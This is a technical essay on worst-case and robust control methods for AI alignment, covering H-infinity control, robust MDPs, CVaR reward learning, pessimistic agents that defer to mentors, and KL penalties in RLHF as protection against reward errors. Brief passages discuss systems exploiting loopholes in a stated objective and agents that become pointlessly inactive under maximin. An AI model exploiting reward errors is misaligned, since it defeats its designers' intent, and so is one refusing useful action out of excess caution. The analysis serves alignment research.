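Elija Perrier's position paper *Out of Control* proposes to organise AI alignment around formal control theory. It divides an AI system into ten layers, from hardware through training and model behaviour up to society, and examines which quantities people can measure and adjust at each. The aim is to combine guarantees across layers and find conflicts between safety methods.

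In the paper's worked example, the state is the vector $w_t$ of a model's parameters. A training update $u_t$ changes the parameters directly, with some noise, and a safety score is a linear function of them plus more noise. The paper applies LQG, using a Kalman filter to estimate the parameters from the score, and cites the separation principle to argue that the result is optimal. But the cost function penalises distance from a target score $y^*$ and from the developer's desired parameters $w^*$, and a developer who knew $w^*$ would have no alignment problem left to solve. The design also has no guaranteed stability margins, because LQG has none.

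Perrier considers the objection that a precisely stated objective invites a system to exploit its loopholes, and replies that every optimisation method has this problem and that worst-case and game-theoretic methods can account for it explicitly. They can do so if someone specifies a set of objectives that includes the intended one, but Perrier doesn't say how to construct such a set. The proposal is more convincing for the lower layers, where engineers can measure voltages, memory use and workloads and already control them with standard methods.

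Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017) warn in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* that most robust optimisation methods perform poorly unless the user can define a small set of environments that very probably contains the true one. They were writing about environments, and measurement can at least help to define that set. The requirement is harder to meet for objectives, because a small set of rewards is likely to miss the true one and a large set may rule out any useful policy.

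In one proposed method, the user defines a measure of undesirable behaviour and a maximum probability for it, and the algorithm returns a new policy only if statistical tests on the data support it. The user has to recognise a bad outcome but need not know which policies cause it. In a simulation of insulin treatment for type 1 diabetes, a standard algorithm often proposed treatments that made dangerously low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalised this. The new algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found safe improvements after three to six months of simulated data. When the evidence was too weak, it kept the existing treatment.

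This approach replaces a set of complete objectives with a limit on one measurable harm, which is much easier to justify. It protects only against harms the user thought to define, and Thomas and colleagues say explicitly that it does not address behaviour the user never considered.

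## Designing for the worst case

Once an engineer has a set of possible disturbances or plants, they usually choose the controller with the best worst-case result over that set. H-infinity control is an exact and efficient method for doing this, and robust Markov decision processes apply the same idea to planning. Rival reward functions are harder to handle this way because they lack a common scale.

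### The disturbance as an opponent

LQG treats disturbances as random noise and minimises the average cost. H-infinity control lets a disturbance take any shape, provided that its total energy is finite. The energy of a signal $w$, written $\|w\|^2$, is the integral of its square over time. Let $w$ collect everything that disturbs the loop, and let $z$ collect everything the designer wants to keep small, such as errors and control effort. If $G$ is the stable closed loop from $w$ to $z$, its *H-infinity norm* is

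$$\|G\|_\infty = \sup_{w \neq 0} \frac{\|z\|}{\|w\|} = \sup_\omega \bar\sigma\big(G(j\omega)\big).$$

The square of the norm is the largest factor by which the loop can amplify a disturbance's energy. The second expression gives the norm as the highest peak of the loop's frequency response.

For example, suppose a plant obeys $\dot{x} = -x + u + w$, the cost is $3x^2 + u^2$, and the controller applies $u = -kx$. The worst disturbance is a long, steady push, for which the ratio of total cost to disturbance energy approaches $(3 + k^2)/(1+k)^2$. LQR gives $k = 1$, and H-infinity control gives $k = 3$.

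| Gain $k$ | Average cost under random noise | Largest energy ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (LQR) | 1 | 1 |
| 3 (H-infinity) | 1.5 | 0.75 |

The worst-case design reduces the largest ratio by a quarter but costs half as much again under ordinary noise.

*Feedback and Optimal Sensitivity* (Zames, 1981) started this line of work by treating the reduction of a loop's sensitivity to disturbances as an optimisation problem. A 1984 method solved the general problem, but it needed several Riccati equations of increasing size and produced complicated controllers. *State-Space Solutions to Standard H2 and H∞ Control Problems* (Doyle, Glover, Khargonekar and Francis, 1989) presented a method that needs only two Riccati equations and produces a controller with no more states than the plant.

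The designer picks a target $\gamma$ and asks whether any controller can bring the norm below it. One Riccati equation, with solution $X$, covers control when the state is known. The other, with solution $Y$, covers estimation. A suitable controller exists exactly when both equations have stabilising solutions with no negative eigenvalues and the largest eigenvalue of $XY$ is less than $\gamma^2$. The designer can lower $\gamma$ until one of these conditions fails. In the example the state is known, so there is one equation:

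$$-2X + 3 - (1 - \gamma^{-2})X^2 = 0 .$$

The equation has no real solution if $\gamma^2$ is below 0.75, so no controller, however complex, can improve on the ratio in the table. As $\gamma$ grows without limit, the controller approaches the LQG design.

These equations also arise in the theory of games between two opponents. The controller chooses $u$ to make $z$ small, and de Souza, Shaked and Fu (1995) describe its opponent as nature, which can pick the worst possible disturbance. That disturbance is a linear function of the state. At the limit in the example it is $w = 4x$, which cancels the pull of the plant and the controller, so the error never dies away. The estimator in an H-infinity controller assumes a disturbance of this kind so, unlike a Kalman filter, it depends on what the designer wants to keep small.

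The resulting controller keeps the energy of $z$ below $\gamma^2$ times the energy of $w$ for every disturbance of finite energy, provided the system starts from rest. This guarantee doesn't limit the average cost, and it covers only the nominal plant. The small-gain theorem extends part of it to other plants. If an unknown stable block feeds $z$ back into $w$, the loop stays stable as long as the block's gain is at most $1/\gamma$. This result doesn't cover errors that enter the loop elsewhere, so the designer still has to know where the model might be wrong.

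### Robust Markov decision processes

A *robust Markov decision process* replaces the single transition model and reward function with a set $\mathcal{U}$ of possible pairs $(P, r)$. The agent looks for the policy with the highest worst-case return over the set. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, note that this problem can be NP-hard in general. Most methods therefore assume that the set is *rectangular*, which means that nature can choose the model for each state separately, without regard to its choices elsewhere. The planner can then work backwards one state at a time:

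$$v(s) = \max_{\pi_s} \min_{(P,r) \in \mathcal{U}_s} \sum_a \pi_s(a)\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')\Big].$$

Here $v(s)$ is the best guaranteed return from state $s$, and $\gamma$ is again the discount factor. The update converges to $v$ when repeated from any starting guess.

Rectangularity can make a planner too cautious. Suppose a drone flies out and back on a day when the wind blows steadily from the east or the west. A headwind adds ten minutes to a leg and a tailwind adds nothing, so the total delay is ten minutes either way. A rectangular set lets the wind reverse between legs, so the planner plans for a delay of twenty minutes. It would then choose a sheltered route that always adds fifteen minutes.

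When only the reward is uncertain, the planner doesn't need this assumption. For each reward, a policy's expected return is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each state, so its worst case over a finite list of rewards is the lowest of several linear functions. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) uses this to find robust policies by linear programming. Uncertain objectives are therefore easier to compute with than uncertain transitions, although harder to compare.

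Hadfield-Menell and colleagues nevertheless used a separate worst case for each step in Lavaland, because it worked better with a limited sample of possible rewards. One sampled reward that penalises lava is then enough to keep the robot out of it. With one worst case for the whole route, a single sampled reward would have to be correct for every terrain.

### Why prepare for the worst?

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave maximin its best-known justification, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*. They consider a person who ranks *acts*, each of which leads to some outcome or lottery in every state of the world. Four of their axioms are ordinary ones. The person can rank all acts consistently, and the ranking has no sudden jumps. An act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall, and the person is not indifferent between all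 acts. The other two axioms are weaker than the independence axiom of standard expected utility, which they replace:

- *Certainty independence*: if the person mixes two acts, in the same proportion, with an outcome that is the same in every state, their order does not change.
- *Uncertainty aversion*: if two acts are equally good, a random mixture of them is at least as good as either.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that preferences satisfy all six axioms exactly when the person has one utility function $u$ and a set $C$ of probability distributions, and ranks each act $f$ by

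$$\min_{p \in C} \mathbb{E}_p[u(f)] .$$

Suppose an urn contains red and black balls, and $C$ allows any chance of red from 0.25 to 0.75. A bet that pays 1 on red is worth 0.25 in the worst case, and so is the same bet on black. Choosing the colour by tossing a fair coin wins half the time whatever the urn contains, so it is worth 0.5. Someone who gave red a single probability of 0.5 would already value each bet at 0.5 and see no benefit in tossing the coin.

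After economists began to apply robust control to monetary policy, Christopher Sims objected in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (2001). He accepted that maximin might describe how some people behave, but doubted that policymakers should adopt it. Someone who breaks the standard axioms of rational choice can make a series of choices that each look reasonable but together guarantee a loss. Someone who follows a worst-case rule also acts as if they held particular beliefs, and these may be absurd. In practice, researchers often considered small, mathematically convenient deviations from one model and left out larger uncertainties. Sims still thought worst-case analysis could help people find and examine possible beliefs.

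Defenders have a good reply to the objection about inconsistent choices. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed in 2003 that an agent with a rectangular set of probabilities can update all of them without wanting to abandon its earlier plan. But the set then has to include combinations that cannot happen, as it did for the drone. In reply to the objection about implied beliefs, Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent, the leading advocates of robust control in economics, recommend calculating the worst-case model and checking whether it is plausible. Neither reply determines which errors to include, and neither do the axioms, which guarantee that a set exists but not that it matches the evidence.

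### Two rewards with no common scale

Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem uses many probability distributions but only one utility function, so it fits uncertainty about a plant better than uncertainty about an objective. Its axiom of certainty independence relies on outcomes that are equally good in every state. When the states are rival reward functions, nobody can identify such an outcome without deciding how to compare the rewards.

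Suppose reward $R_1$ gives option A a value of 6 and option B a value of 3, while $R_2$ gives A 2 and B 4. *Maximin* compares the lowest values, 2 for A and 3 for B, and picks B. *Minimax regret* looks at how far each option could fall short of the best one. A could fall short by 2, if $R_2$ is right, and B by 3, if $R_1$ is right, so this rule picks A. An equal-weight average also picks A, by 4 to 3.5. Multiplying $R_2$ by 10 or adding 5 to it changes no preference under $R_2$, but it can change the choice:

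| Version of $R_2$ | Values of A and B under $R_2$ | Maximin | Minimax regret | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 and 4 | B | A | A |
| Multiplied by 10 | 20 and 40 | A | B | B |
| Plus 5 | 7 and 9 | A | A | A |

Minimax regret doesn't depend on the added constant, because it compares options under the same reward before comparing across rewards. It still depends on the multiplier, as averaging does.

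Letting the agent randomise doesn't solve the problem. With the original numbers, choosing A one time in five and B otherwise gives an expected value of 3.6 under either reward, which beats the 3 that B guarantees. This mixture is a best choice for an agent that gives $R_1$ a probability of 0.4. After the multiplication, a maximin agent always chooses A, as if $R_1$ were certain. Sims's advice to examine the implied beliefs is useful here, because the implied probability of $R_1$ has risen from 40% to 100% without any new evidence.

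Robust control avoids the problem because it evaluates every plant in the set with the same cost function. The engineer still has to decide how much an error matters relative to control effort, but only once for the whole set.

One remedy is to *normalise* the rewards, for instance by giving the worst option 0 and the best option 1 under each reward. This removes the effect of arbitrary units, but the choice can then depend on options that nobody wants. With only A and B, each option gets 1 under one reward and 0 under the other, so A and B tie under all three rules. Suppose we add an option C that is never better than A or B. If C is worth 0 under $R_1$ and 2 under $R_2$, the worst normalised value is 0 for A and 0.5 for B, so maximin picks B. If C is instead worth 3 under $R_1$ and 0 under $R_2$, maximin picks A.

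Limiting the reward's weights avoids this dependence on other options. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) describes a worst-case bound for rewards that are weighted sums of features, where each feature lies between 0 and 1 and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. The worst reward puts all its weight on one feature, so a policy's largest possible loss relative to a demonstrator is the largest gap between them in any feature's expected total. The features now set the common scale, so if a designer doubles the amount of noise that corresponds to a feature value of 1, the largest possible loss from a given noise problem halves.

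### When doing nothing wins

Maximin ignores how likely each possibility is. The delivery robot that crossed the lawn when it averaged over rewards would stay where it was under maximin, because crossing loses 50 under one possible reward. It would stay even if the chance of that reward were one in a billion.

If doing nothing is worth 0 under every possible reward, a maximin agent prefers an action only if it is worth more than 0 under all of them. Adding rewards to the set can only make this test harder to pass, so in a wide enough set every action fails. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a designer can give any option this advantage by shifting the features so that the option always scores 0. When they fixed the value of the starting state at 0, the robot had a reason to stay there whenever its uncertainty was high.

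Simulations show the same pattern. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) tested a planner that used the worst-case reward and another that subtracted the variance of the reward. Both kept the robot close to its starting point. Brown and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy motorway.

Wide uncertainty sets also reduce performance in engineering, as the very slow controller for the flexible beam showed. But on an unstable plant, doing nothing lets errors grow, so the worst-case calculation doesn't automatically favor inaction. An agent that plans medical treatment should likewise count the harm of withholding treatment. The calculation automatically favors inaction only when the designer has fixed the value of inaction in advance or is much more certain about it than about the value of the alternatives.

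### Comparing with a demonstrator

A person who demonstrates the task can provide a better reference point than inaction. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), choose a policy to maximise

$$\min_{w} \big[\, w \cdot \mu(\pi) - w \cdot \mu_E \,\big],$$

where $\mu(\pi)$ lists the policy's expected feature totals, $\mu_E$ lists the demonstrator's, and the weights $w$ are non-negative and add up to 1. Subtracting the demonstrator's score removes any constant added to a reward, and the limit on the weights sets their overall scale. The policy may be a random mixture of several policies.

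The best mixture does at least as well as the demonstrator under any allowed weights. To see why, suppose the opponent had to reveal the weights first. The agent could then choose the best policy for those weights, which would score at least as well as the demonstrator. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the game has the same value when the agent goes first. In practice the agent works from sample demonstrations, so a small error remains.

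The algorithm finds the mixture by repeatedly computing the best policy for the current weights and then shifting weight towards the features on which that policy did relatively badly. Syed and Schapire tested it in a driving simulation with features for speed, collisions and leaving the road. One demonstrator drove fast and had 1.1 collisions per second. An earlier method that matches the demonstrator's feature totals copied this rate, while the new algorithm drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions per second. A second demonstrator drove slowly and tried to crash, and had 2.23 collisions per second. The algorithm learned from this demonstrator to drive at medium speed without colliding or leaving the road.

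These improvements depend on knowing whether each feature is good or bad. If the designer isn't sure, the set of rewards must include both possibilities for every feature. The best guaranteed advantage over the demonstrator is then zero, and the algorithm imitates the demonstrator. Imitation is usually more useful than inaction, but the agent still can't correct the demonstrator's mistakes.

### Averaging over the bad cases

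Another way to limit pessimism is to give weight to bad possibilities in proportion to how likely they are. The *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) of a policy at level $\alpha$ is its average return over the worst $1-\alpha$ share of the probability. At $\alpha = 0.95$, for example, it averages over the worst 5%. Brown and colleagues combine this with the ordinary average:

$$\max_\pi\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[J(\pi;P,R)\big] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[J(\pi;P,R)\big].$$

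Setting $\lambda$ to 1 makes the agent risk-neutral, and lower values make it more cautious. In one example, a factory can replace the parts of an ageing machine or leave them. Leaving them costs little on average but could prove very expensive. With $\lambda = 1$ the factory never replaces parts, while with $\lambda = 0$ and $\alpha = 0.99$ it always replaces them in the oldest machines and sometimes does so earlier.

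Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, extended the method to continuous movements and unknown dynamics. In one simulation, a robot could take a short cut through grey terrain with an uncertain bonus or penalty:

| Value of entering grey terrain | −500 | −40 | 0 | +40 | +50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

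The average is +5, but the average over the worst 10% is −270. At high values of $\lambda$ the robot went straight through, and at low values it took a longer route.

Agents then inferred the possible rewards from a few comparisons between demonstrations. TrashBot had to collect rubbish and stay out of a grey border. Reacher, a robot arm, had to reach a target without entering a region that no demonstration had covered. The alternatives in the table include an agent that optimised the average inferred reward and four other imitation methods.

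| Task and measure | Average reward | Best of the other four | With CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrashBot: rubbish collected | 1.6 | 3.4 | 8.4 |
| TrashBot: steps in grey border | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Reacher: steps at target | 94.5 | 39.9 | 102.0 |
| Reacher: steps in uncertain region | 13.5 | 2.1 | 1.7 |

In the Atari game Boxing, the CVaR agent scored 23.9 and the best alternative scored 1.7. The TrashBot result shows that a cautious agent need not be inactive. The comparisons left it unclear whether people valued collecting rubbish or just being in the white area, because the two usually went together. The agent that optimised the average reward could score well by staying in the white area. Many of the possible rewards penalised that, so the cautious agent collected rubbish, which earned reward more reliably.

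The evidence has limits. Javed and colleagues report results for the best-performing $\lambda$ on TrashBot and Boxing, which probably overstates their method's performance on those tasks. On Reacher, they used only three training runs per method, and their method's advantage at the target was small compared with the variation between results. Each of these three tasks had only two or three features, which the experimenters chose. Training could become unstable when $\lambda$ was close to 0.

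CVaR doesn't remove the scale problem. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are equally likely and $\alpha = 0.5$, CVaR is the lower of the two values, so the choice reverses exactly as it does under maximin. The choice also depends on whether return is measured absolutely or relative to a demonstrator. Brown and colleagues gave an agent one demonstration that stayed on white squares, which left the penalty for red squares unclear. The most cautious policy by absolute return took a shortcut through a red square, because the longer white route might also carry a penalty, while the most cautious policy relative to the demonstrator avoided red entirely.

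### Asking a mentor

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), a pessimistic agent asks for help instead of doing nothing. The agent assigns probabilities to many *world-models*, each of which predicts observations and rewards from the whole history so far. It takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches $\beta$, and plans for the worst of them. If its worst-case value is zero, it hands the next decision to a mentor. It also does so if the mentor would do better by more than a random margin, according to a randomly drawn guess about the world and the mentor's policy.

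Every reward lies between 0 and 1 and the agent observes the rewards as it goes, so all the models share a scale. Cohen and Hutter prove that if the true model is among the agent's models, the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. The agent can also improve on the mentor. In one example, heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives a half, and the mentor chooses between them by tossing a fair coin. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

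Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event $E$ that is simple enough to compute, consider a model $\mu_E$ that matches the true world $\mu$ until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No evidence can rule this model out before $E$ happens. If $\beta$ is high enough, the model stays in the agent's set, so any plan that would immediately cause $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then picks another action or asks the mentor. The probability that it ever causes $E$ for the first time is at most

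$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)},$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the probability that the agent initially gives to the true world, and $c_E$ is the initial probability of $\mu_E$ divided by $w(\mu)$. If $w(\mu) = 0.1$ and $c_E = 0.01$, keeping the risk below 1% requires $\beta$ to be above 0.99999.

Designers do not have to list the harmful events, which is an advantage over sets of rewards with a fixed list of features. The theorem also applies when the reward signal is a poor proxy, since an agent that could raise its reward only through an unprecedented event would still avoid that event. But computing the agent's beliefs and plans is intractable except for very simple classes of models. Cohen and Hutter note that robust planning methods that assume bounded errors in every state have a different problem, because the agent would have to visit the failure states to establish those bounds.

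The pessimistic agent learns from the mentor which new events are acceptable. If the mentor does something harmful even once, that sets a precedent, and the theorem no longer rules out the agent repeating it.

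## Penalties that act as a hidden adversary

Maximin ignores how likely a disaster is. A softer rule lets an imagined adversary change the agent's probabilities but penalizes the adversary for each change, so an unlikely disaster counts for less than a likely one. Control engineers, economists and AI researchers all use versions of this rule. The same mathematics shows that the KL penalty in RLHF protects a policy against some errors in its reward, and it can be used to identify errors that the penalty doesn't protect against.

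### An adversary that has to pay

Let $p$ be an agent's beliefs about the uncertain reward $r$ of some option. The adversary replaces $p$ with another distribution $Q$ to lower the average reward, and pays a price $\beta$ for each unit of KL divergence between them. The option's score is what remains after the adversary's best move:

$$\inf_Q \big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, p) \big\} = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

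To derive the right-hand side, let $Z = \mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$ and define $Q^*(r) = p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}/Z$. This *tilted* distribution moves probability towards low rewards. Putting it into the definition of KL divergence gives, for every $Q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, p) = \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, Q^*) - \beta \log Z .$$

Only the first term on the right depends on $Q$. It is zero when $Q = Q^*$ and positive otherwise, so the adversary does best by choosing $Q^*$.

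Suppose the reward is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability:

| Price $\beta$ | Adversary's probability of $-1$ | Average reward under $Q^*$ | Payment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 | −0.10 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 1 | 0.88 | −0.76 | 0.33 | −0.43 |
| 0.1 | almost 1 | −1.00 | 0.07 | −0.93 |

At a high price the score is close to the ordinary average, 0. As the price falls, it approaches the minimum, −1.

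The delivery robot from earlier gains 1 by crossing a lawn but has a 1% chance of losing 50. At $\beta = 50$, crossing has a score of 0.12, so the robot crosses. If the loss becomes a hundred times larger and a hundred times less likely, the average payoff hardly changes, but the score falls to about −4,540 and the robot stays put.

The rule does not put rival reward functions on a common scale. In the earlier example, option A was worth 6 under $R_1$ and 2 under $R_2$, and option B was worth 3 and 4. If the two rewards are equally likely and $\beta = 1$, the rule prefers B, which scores 3.4 to A's 2.7. Multiplying $R_2$ by 10 reverses the preference, because A then scores 6.7 and B scores 3.7.

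The adversary also cannot introduce a possibility that the agent gives zero probability, because the KL divergence would then be infinite. If the agent's hypotheses leave out the true reward, the adversary cannot add it, however small the penalty's weight.

### Risk-sensitive control

Engineers first met this formula as a way of penalising risk. An ordinary optimal controller minimises the average of a total cost $C$. A *risk-sensitive* controller minimises

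$$\frac{1}{\theta} \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\theta C}\big].$$

With $C = -r$ and $\theta = 1/\beta$, this is the adversarial score with its sign reversed. *Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization* (2026) explains that a positive $\theta$ penalises variation in the cost and makes the controller risk-averse, while a negative $\theta$ makes it risk-seeking.

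In *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria*, Jacobson (1973) solved the problem for linear plants with quadratic costs. The best controller is still linear, but its gain, unlike the LQR gain, depends on the size of the process noise. He also showed that such controllers are the solutions of games against an opponent. Peter Whittle later extended the theory to plants with noisy measurements.

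The adversary links this theory to H-infinity control. When the noise is normally distributed, the adversary's best move is to shift the mean. Shifting the mean of noise with variance 1 by $w$ produces a KL divergence of $w^2/2$, so a penalty of $\beta$ per unit of KL divergence equals a penalty of $\beta/2$ per unit of disturbance energy, $w^2$. H-infinity control penalizes its adversary by $\gamma^2$ per unit of that energy, so the two games match when $\gamma^2 = \beta/2 = 1/(2\theta)$.

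For the plant $\dot{x} = -x + u + w$ from the previous section, with cost $3x^2 + u^2$ and noise of intensity 1, the gains are:

| $\theta$ | Gain $k$ | Average cost under random noise | Largest energy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (LQR) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1.5 | 1.05 | 0.84 |
| 2/3 (H-infinity) | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

The setting in the middle row achieves almost two thirds of the possible reduction in the worst-case ratio and performs only 5% worse under ordinary noise. A designer who can choose how heavily to penalize the adversary can therefore choose a compromise between the two extremes.

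Above $\theta = 2/3$, the risk-sensitive cost becomes infinite on long enough runs, whatever the controller does. *On the Convergence of the Iterative Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Algorithm* (2019) gives the general condition for linear plants over a fixed period, which is that the objective is undefined when $\theta$ times the noise variance is too large given the curvature of the cost. The exponential of the quadratic cost then grows faster than the probability of large noise falls, so very rare events dominate the average. A similar failure can occur with reward models at every penalty weight.

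### Savers who distrust their model

Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought these methods into economics to describe people who suspect that their model of the economy is wrong. *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”* (Hansen and Sargent, 2004) describes a game in which a person chooses how to act while an opponent adds errors to the random shocks and faces a penalty that grows with their size. The person treats the model as a good approximation and uses the opponent only to find a plan that works on similar models.

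For linear models with quadratic objectives, this person acts exactly like someone who trusts the model but has risk-sensitive preferences. The calculation still separates into two steps, as with LQG. The person first works out the best plan for a known future, then fills in forecasts. Distrust changes only the forecasts, which come from the tilted model.

Hansen and Sargent illustrate this with a household whose income process they fitted to US data. A household that trusts its model expects the gap between its actual and ideal consumption to stay constant. Slight distrust makes it save more, so it expects the gap to shrink by 0.24% per period. A household that trusts its model would follow the same plan if its discount factor, which measures patience, were 0.9995 instead of 0.9971.

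An observer with only the savings data therefore could not tell whether a household distrusts its model or is patient, and patience is part of its objective. This adds to the ambiguity of inferring rewards from behaviour. Other evidence can help, because the two kinds of household value risky assets differently.

The economist must still choose how heavily to penalize the adversary. Hansen, Sargent and Wang (2002), in *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing with Filtering*, base this choice on how easily data could distinguish the nominal model from the worst-case model. They simulate data from each model and count how often a likelihood test picks the wrong one. The average of the two error rates is the *detection-error probability*. If it is near 50%, the models cannot be distinguished from the data, and fear of the worst case is reasonable. If it is near zero, the existing data would probably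 have ruled out the worst-case model already. The economist sets an acceptable error probability and then finds the penalty that produces it.

Suppose a payoff is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and we have 100 past observations. An adversary with penalty parameter $\beta$ shifts the mean to $-1/\beta$.

| Price $\beta$ | Worst-case mean | Detection-error probability |
|---|---|---|
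| 10 | −0.10 | 31% |
| 4 | −0.25 | 11% |
| 2 | −0.50 | 0.6% |

Someone who wants to guard only against models that would go undetected in the data at least 10% of the time would choose a penalty weight of about 4. With 400 observations, the weight should be about 8, because more data rule out more of the alternative models.

A developer could try the same test on a reward model by asking how many human comparisons would reveal a distorted reward. But a distortion may affect only answers that no rater has seen. The detection-error probability then stays at 50% however large the distortion is, so the test sets no limit on its size.

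### A penalty on the policy

In RLHF the KL penalty falls on the policy, and no adversary appears in the objective. It can still protect against errors in the reward. Let $r$ be the written or learned reward and $\Delta$ the amount by which it overrates each action, so that the true reward is $r - \Delta$. Applying the first formula with the policy $\pi$ in place of $Q$, the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ in place of $p$, and $-\Delta$ in place of the reward gives

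$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r - \Delta] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{\Delta/\beta}\big].$$

The left side is the true value of the policy. The first two terms on the right are the objective that RLHF maximises, and the last depends only on the errors and the reference policy. If

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{\Delta/\beta}\big] \le 1 ,$$

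the last term cannot reduce the bound, so the true value is at least as high as the penalised score. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, prove this guarantee for decisions over many steps, with the condition holding in every state. They also show that maximising the penalised score is the same as maximising the worst true value over all the rewards that meet the condition.

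One of their examples has two actions worth 1.1 and 0.8, and a reference policy that picks each half the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy picks the first action 95% of the time. The worst allowed reward lowers the first action's value by 0.06 and raises the second's by 0.24, so both are worth 1.04. The policy then can't improve by changing its probabilities, and its penalised score is also 1.04. In general, the worst case lowers an action's reward by $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, so it reduces the rewards of actions that the policy takes more often than the reference does.

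The condition limits what the guarantee covers:

- It excludes a reward that is lower than the written one for every action. Some actions have to be underrated if others are overrated.
- The written reward must not overrate the reference policy's behaviour on average. If people have misjudged ordinary behaviour as well as unusual behaviour, the true reward is outside the set.
- It allows larger errors for actions that the reference policy rarely takes. An action with a reference probability of one half can be overrated by at most $0.69\beta$, and one with a probability of one in a million by at most $13.8\beta$.

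At $\beta = 0.1$, the last limit is still only 1.4 units of reward. If the model gives such a rare answer a score of 5 but the answer's true value is −100, the error is far outside the set.

In an earlier paper, *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021) proved a related result. They showed that a policy trained with a convex penalty is also optimal for an ordinary reward function, the one an adversary would choose if it were penalised for departing from the written reward. When the policy is trained with an entropy penalty, which favours spreading probability over many actions, the adversary's penalty grows exponentially as it lowers a reward.

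Derman and colleagues worked in the other direction, from a set of rewards to a penalty. Suppose the errors for all the actions in a state form a vector of length at most $\alpha$. In the worst case, the expected reward in that state then falls by $\alpha\|\pi_s\|$, where $\|\pi_s\|$ is the length of the vector of action probabilities. With two actions and $\alpha = 1$, a policy that always takes the same action can lose 1, while one that mixes them equally can lose only 0.71. Mixing helps because a larger error in one action leaves less room for errors in the others. The earlier ball of rewards limited each error separately and gave the planner no reason to change its policy.

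Derman and colleagues also found a set that corresponds to the KL penalty, but it changes with the policy. Brekelmans and colleagues' set is larger and, for a KL penalty, depends only on the reference policy and the penalty's coefficient. A designer can therefore specify it before training, as an engineer specifies an uncertainty set before designing a controller.

Replacing an explicit worst case with a penalty can also make computation much faster. Derman and colleagues evaluated a policy on a grid of 25 squares with uncertain rewards and transitions. Solving the worst-case problem directly took 54.8 seconds, while using equivalent penalties gave the same values in 0.02 seconds. A penalty on the policy alone covers only errors in the reward, so the uncertain transitions needed an extra penalty that depends on the values of future states.

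A stronger penalty protects the agent more but lowers its score. Brekelmans and colleagues show this with an agent that receives 5 for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. When the agent is in the square beside the pill, the hidden adversary lowers the reward for stepping onto the pill and raises the reward for moving towards the water. With a strong penalty, the agent withstands larger changes to these rewards but takes poor actions more often.

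### Three penalties with similar formulas

KL divergence has now appeared in three roles, and it is easy to credit one with the protection that another provides.

| Penalty on changes to | Who pays | What it protects against | Effect of a higher price |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Adversary | Errors in how the plant behaves | Less caution |
| Beliefs about the reward | Adversary | Doubts the agent already has about its reward | Less caution |
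| The policy | Agent | Reward errors that satisfy the condition above | Policy stays closer to the reference |

A larger KL coefficient can mean less protection if it penalizes an adversary, because it weakens the adversary, or more protection if it penalizes a policy, because it restrains the policy. Penalizing an adversary is different from giving it a fixed limit, although the penalty in one problem often corresponds to a limit in the other. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) connects both kinds of game with Gilboa and Schmeidler's maximin theory.

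*Risk ambiguity and misspecification* distinguishes doubt about the probabilities of several models from doubt about whether each model is correct. An adversary that reweights a list of reward functions addresses only the first kind.

### Scoring answers with an uncertain reward model

The penalty on beliefs has a direct use in RLHF. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace a reward model's single score for an answer with a probability distribution over scores. The developer then trains the policy on

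$$\tilde r(x,y) = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big],$$

where $p$ is the distribution for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. One source of such a distribution is an *ensemble*, a group of reward models that score the same answer.

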